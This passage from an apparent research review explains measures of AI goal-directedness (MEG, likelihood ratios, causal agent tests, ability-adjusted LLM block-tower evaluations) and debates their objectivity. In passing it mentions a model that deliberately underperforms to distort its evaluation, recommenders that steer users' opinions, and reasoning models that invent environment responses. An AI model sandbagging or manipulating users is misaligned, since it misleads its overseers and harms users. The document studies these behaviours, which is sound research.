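The random mover was classified as a device with 92% probability, but neither explanation was good. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance would have scored 138.6, better than either. A high probability of "device" may therefore mean only that the agent explanation was slightly worse.

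The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo can play well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. But a full description of its reactions would be an enormous list of numbers, which is much longer than "it wants to win at Go."

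### How much a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy's actions.

They first need a prediction of what something with a given goal would do, without assuming that it is any good at it. For each level of success, they take the policy that achieves that level while otherwise being as random as possible. For a single decision, this policy picks action a in situation s with probability

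π_β(a | s) = e^(βU(a, s)) / Σ e^(βU(a′, s))

where U is the expected utility of an action, the sum runs over all available actions, and β stands for competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. (In longer tasks, a value that includes later decisions replaces U.) The score of a policy π that chooses among n actions is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n))]

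The expectation is over runs of π, and the sum adds up its decisions.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β makes the model do the same, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69.

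A mouse that always goes right scores 0, because it moves toward the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69. MEG therefore needs varied situations just as much as convergence tests do.

MacDermott and colleagues proved several useful properties:

- Multiplying every utility by the same non-zero number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged.
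- Random action scores 0. A policy that always takes the only best action scores the maximum, which is log n for each decision, so longer tasks allow higher scores.
- A policy scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect.
- If a policy can affect a later outcome only through some earlier one, it scores at least as highly for the earlier outcome, provided the tester considers every possible utility function over each. A tester can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting years for the outcome.

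The first property also holds when the utility function is multiplied by −1, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for goal-directedness toward it. To fix this, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

A test of the measure used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and a goal in the top right corner. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. When an agent moved at random 10% of the time and optimally otherwise, its score for the true reward was 2.4. With 90% random moves, the score was 0.008.

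An agent that always acted optimally scored 37.8, so a modest error rate removed most of the score. This is probably because a single β has to fit every decision. A mistake beside the cliff loses far more reward than one in the open, so if β is high enough to predict mostly good moves in the open, it predicts almost no mistakes near the cliff. MEG can therefore give a low score to an agent that has the goal but makes errors.

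A tester who doesn't know the goal can search a family of goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a small neural network that could represent many utility functions. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but the best score found in the search stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

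The score depends heavily on which goals the tester considers. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would reveal little. They also treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, because the tester may not have measured whatever the system is pursuing.

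### A ratio of likelihoods

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a policy might have arisen. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a near-optimal policy for it. Their score for a policy π₀ is

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random policy)

In one variant, the random reward is *sparse*, meaning that only a few states give a reward. Xu and Rivera expect this to favour far-sighted policies.

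The always-right policy in a five-cell corridor illustrates the sparse version. With two actions in each cell, there are 2⁵ = 32 fixed policies, so a random draw picks "always right" with probability 1/32. If the reward is in one randomly chosen cell and the episode continues after the agent gets there, "always right" is the best policy only when the reward is in the right-hand cell, which has probability 1/5. The score is the second probability divided by the first, or 6.4. Calculating it doesn't require checking whether the policy responds to its observations.

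Counting policies like this is infeasible in larger problems, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict how a policy arose. If it assigns probability p to "random reward", and both origins were equally likely beforehand, the score is p/(1 − p). They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful feature was whether the policy took actions that left it in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less often and could reach more states.

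This clue fits an agent that keeps its options open, but it would count against one that reaches its target and stays there, even though a convergence test counts that behaviour as evidence of goal-directedness.

### Whether a system would act differently

All these methods work from what a system does in the situations it meets. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe shows "behaviour" that looks ideal for stopping the flow. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

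In their main example, a mouse on ice steps left or right. It goes where it intended with probability p and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, choosing right gives 0.70 and choosing left gives 0.30. If the experimenter changes the ice so that p = 0.25, the two numbers swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the new ice should start choosing left.

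The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter delivers the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse goes. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the idea to systems that recommend content. Such a system might push people toward extreme opinions because this makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. But if developers build that model from data on past users, it will reflect how recommendations change people's opinions. If people had reacted differently, both the model and the trained recommender would have been different. By this test, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, but observing that opinions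 become more extreme would not be enough to show this.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it would keep doing the same thing if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Ashby's homeostat would pass. A trained policy with frozen weights generally fails, because it would adapt only if retrained. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent in the policy's case, and the thermostat and its designer together as the agent in the thermostat's. A language model with frozen weights could still pass, however, if it read in its prompt that left and right were reversed and acted accordingly.

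They prove that, under certain assumptions, a series of such experiments will correctly identify every decision and goal in a system. These assumptions are demanding, because the experimenter must be able to alter how each variable responds to its causes, and the agents must learn of each change and respond optimally. The procedure also wrongly identifies two agents that share a goal as a single agent.

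MacDermott and colleagues complain that the verdict can depend on how the modeller labels the variables, and they prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that MEG may not carry over to new situations, and suggest that applying it under the kinds of change Kenton and colleagues describe might help.

### Separating a missing goal from a missing skill

A language model that builds a poor tower out of blocks may not be trying very hard, or it may be bad at judging their heights. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring the relevant abilities first. Their score is

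GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

The score has the same form as Lee and McShea's correction for chance, except that the upper limit is what the model itself could have achieved. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, a model with full use of its abilities would reach 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm. Its score is 0.5. If the best possible tower is 18 cm, using that as the upper limit would give 0.33.

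The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10%, and a model can take as many measurements as it likes. There were four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them;
- given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible;
- do the same but also build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia;
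- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The researchers estimated a model's abilities by testing it on each part of the job separately, such as finding the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that made the same errors but otherwise did everything right.

They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. None was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built the towers without doing so.

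The third task shows how this score differs from a success rate. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they built the towers about as well as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build, but did no better than the others on the full task, so it scored lower.

Conversation length could not fully explain the Gemini models' shortfall. Because models may get worse as a conversation gets longer, Everitt and colleagues led them through the parts of the task one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

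Another experiment resembled Russell's test of persistence. A model built a tower from 15 blocks, the tower fell, and the model could give up or start again. The models that rebuilt most also tended to score high on the main tasks, but the three Gemini models, out of eight models in total, didn't fit the pattern.

A low score could still mean that a model is bad at planning, because measuring its ability on each part of a task separately doesn't test whether it can combine the parts. However, Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach. A low score could also reflect a competing goal, such as brevity, which developers often train for. A model that deliberately underperformed on the separate parts would appear less capable than it is, which would raise its score.

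The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. They also tried some reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, but these often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Two models scored near the maximum, so tasks with five blocks are probably too easy to reveal much about current systems.

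### Looking inside the network

Two goals can produce the same behaviour, so some researchers look for signs of a goal in a network's internal activity. If they find information there, they still need to test whether the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map from their language model's activity, but replacing the activity in any one layer never changed the model's move.

In 2025, Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues decoded plans from the activity of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Altering those plans changed the networks' behaviour, which shows that the plans help cause it. A decoded plan also lets a tester predict the route before the network has moved. It doesn't identify the goal, however, since a plan to push a box onto a certain square fits both "solve the puzzle" and "cover that square".

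Xu and Rivera looked for a more general sign of goal-directedness. They fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others from one random token per passage, which they compare to a sparse reward. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even when the copies were trained on a different set of maths problems. But they didn't show that learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed, so the classifier may only detect how a model was trained.

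In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify the task from the raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can perform the same task.

The experiment is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The weights completely determine what a network does, so they must contain the information about which task it performs. Running each network on examples of both tasks would probably reveal it. The result shows that this kind of classifier couldn't extract that information from the weights, which is a problem with the method.

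Their other reasons are better. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They also cite experiments in which mice learned a task by tracking their progress through it, without needing an explicit representation of the goal. In both cases, someone who searched the mouse's brain for a representation of the goal would find none and might wrongly conclude that the mouse had no goal.

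### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. On their view, a score only measures how well someone's model fits a system. They support this with a series of difficult cases.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, the mouse's grid contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random, and MEG scores both 0. They object that no behaviour could score higher in this grid, so a score of 0 can't show that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues can agree, since they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal. A tester can get such evidence by adding cheese to the grid.

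In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models its choices. Its MEG score doesn't seem to depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. If both moves lead to the same utility, every policy does equally well, so the model can only predict random action and the score is 0.

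The granularity problem is harder because any goal can be made more specific by adding another condition, and no finite series of tests can rule out every addition. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want it now or be willing to wait. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under two hours.

But many of these differences affect behaviour, so a tester can detect them by offering a different cheese or delaying the meal. If two descriptions lead to the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, choosing the wrong one doesn't make predictions worse. Nobody can list those situations in advance, though. For example, a developer who has established that an agent wants to finish its task may not have thought to ask whether it wants to finish it by any means.

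Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one sees the other move away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Because each has to reason about what the other is thinking, the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Every chess position has a definite result under perfect play, even though nobody can calculate most of those results.

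Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on the goals, surroundings and baseline that a tester chooses. Speed depends on a frame of reference in much the same way, and people who agree on the frame still get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions, but would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations without first defining the agents' goals. Researchers would still have to decide what to record in the simulation.

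### Four policies compared

A three-cell corridor shows how the tests differ. The agent starts in the middle and gets one step, and a mark is at the left or right end with equal probability. One policy picks a direction at random, one always picks right, and one picks the direction of the mark. A fourth, the clumsy mark-seeker, also picks the direction of the mark, but its wheels slip nine times out of ten and it stays in the middle.

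| Test | Random | Always right | Mark-seeker | Clumsy mark-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, corrected for chance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Agent or device | neither fits well | device | close call | close call |
| MEG for reaching the mark | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Xu and Rivera's ratio | not applicable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adapts if left and right swap, with frozen weights | no | no | no | no |
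| Ability-adjusted score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice changes if someone alters its internal record of the mark | no | no | yes | yes |

The clumsy mark-seeker arrives 10% of the time, and a random policy with the same bad wheels arrives 5% of the time, so the mark-seeker's arrival score is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. It gets the maximum MEG score because MEG depends on which direction it chooses. It also gets the maximum ability-adjusted score because no policy could do better with those wheels.

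If instead the wheels worked but the policy picked the wrong direction 40% of the time, its arrival score would be 0.2 and its MEG only 0.02. An ability-adjusted score could still be high, but only if the tester had other evidence that the policy can't reliably tell left from right.

Some entries depend on further assumptions. "Always right" counts as a device only if the observer doesn't include the right-hand end among the possible goals. Its ability-adjusted score is 0 if it can see the mark. If it can't, the score is undefined, because the best it could do is no better than chance and the formula divides zero by zero. The mark-seekers are a close call for the same reason as the thermostat, since the goal "go to the mark" is hardly simpler than the rule "mark on the left, step left; mark on the right, step right". Xu and Rivera's ratio is 1 for every fixed policy because there is only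 one step to take, so each policy is optimal for an equal share of random rewards.

No policy adapts when the left and right controls are swapped, but the training process can. Suppose training produced "always right" because the mark was always on the right. If the controls had been swapped from the start, the same training would have produced "always left". By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the training process was an agent aiming at the mark, even though the policy it produced does not respond to the mark.
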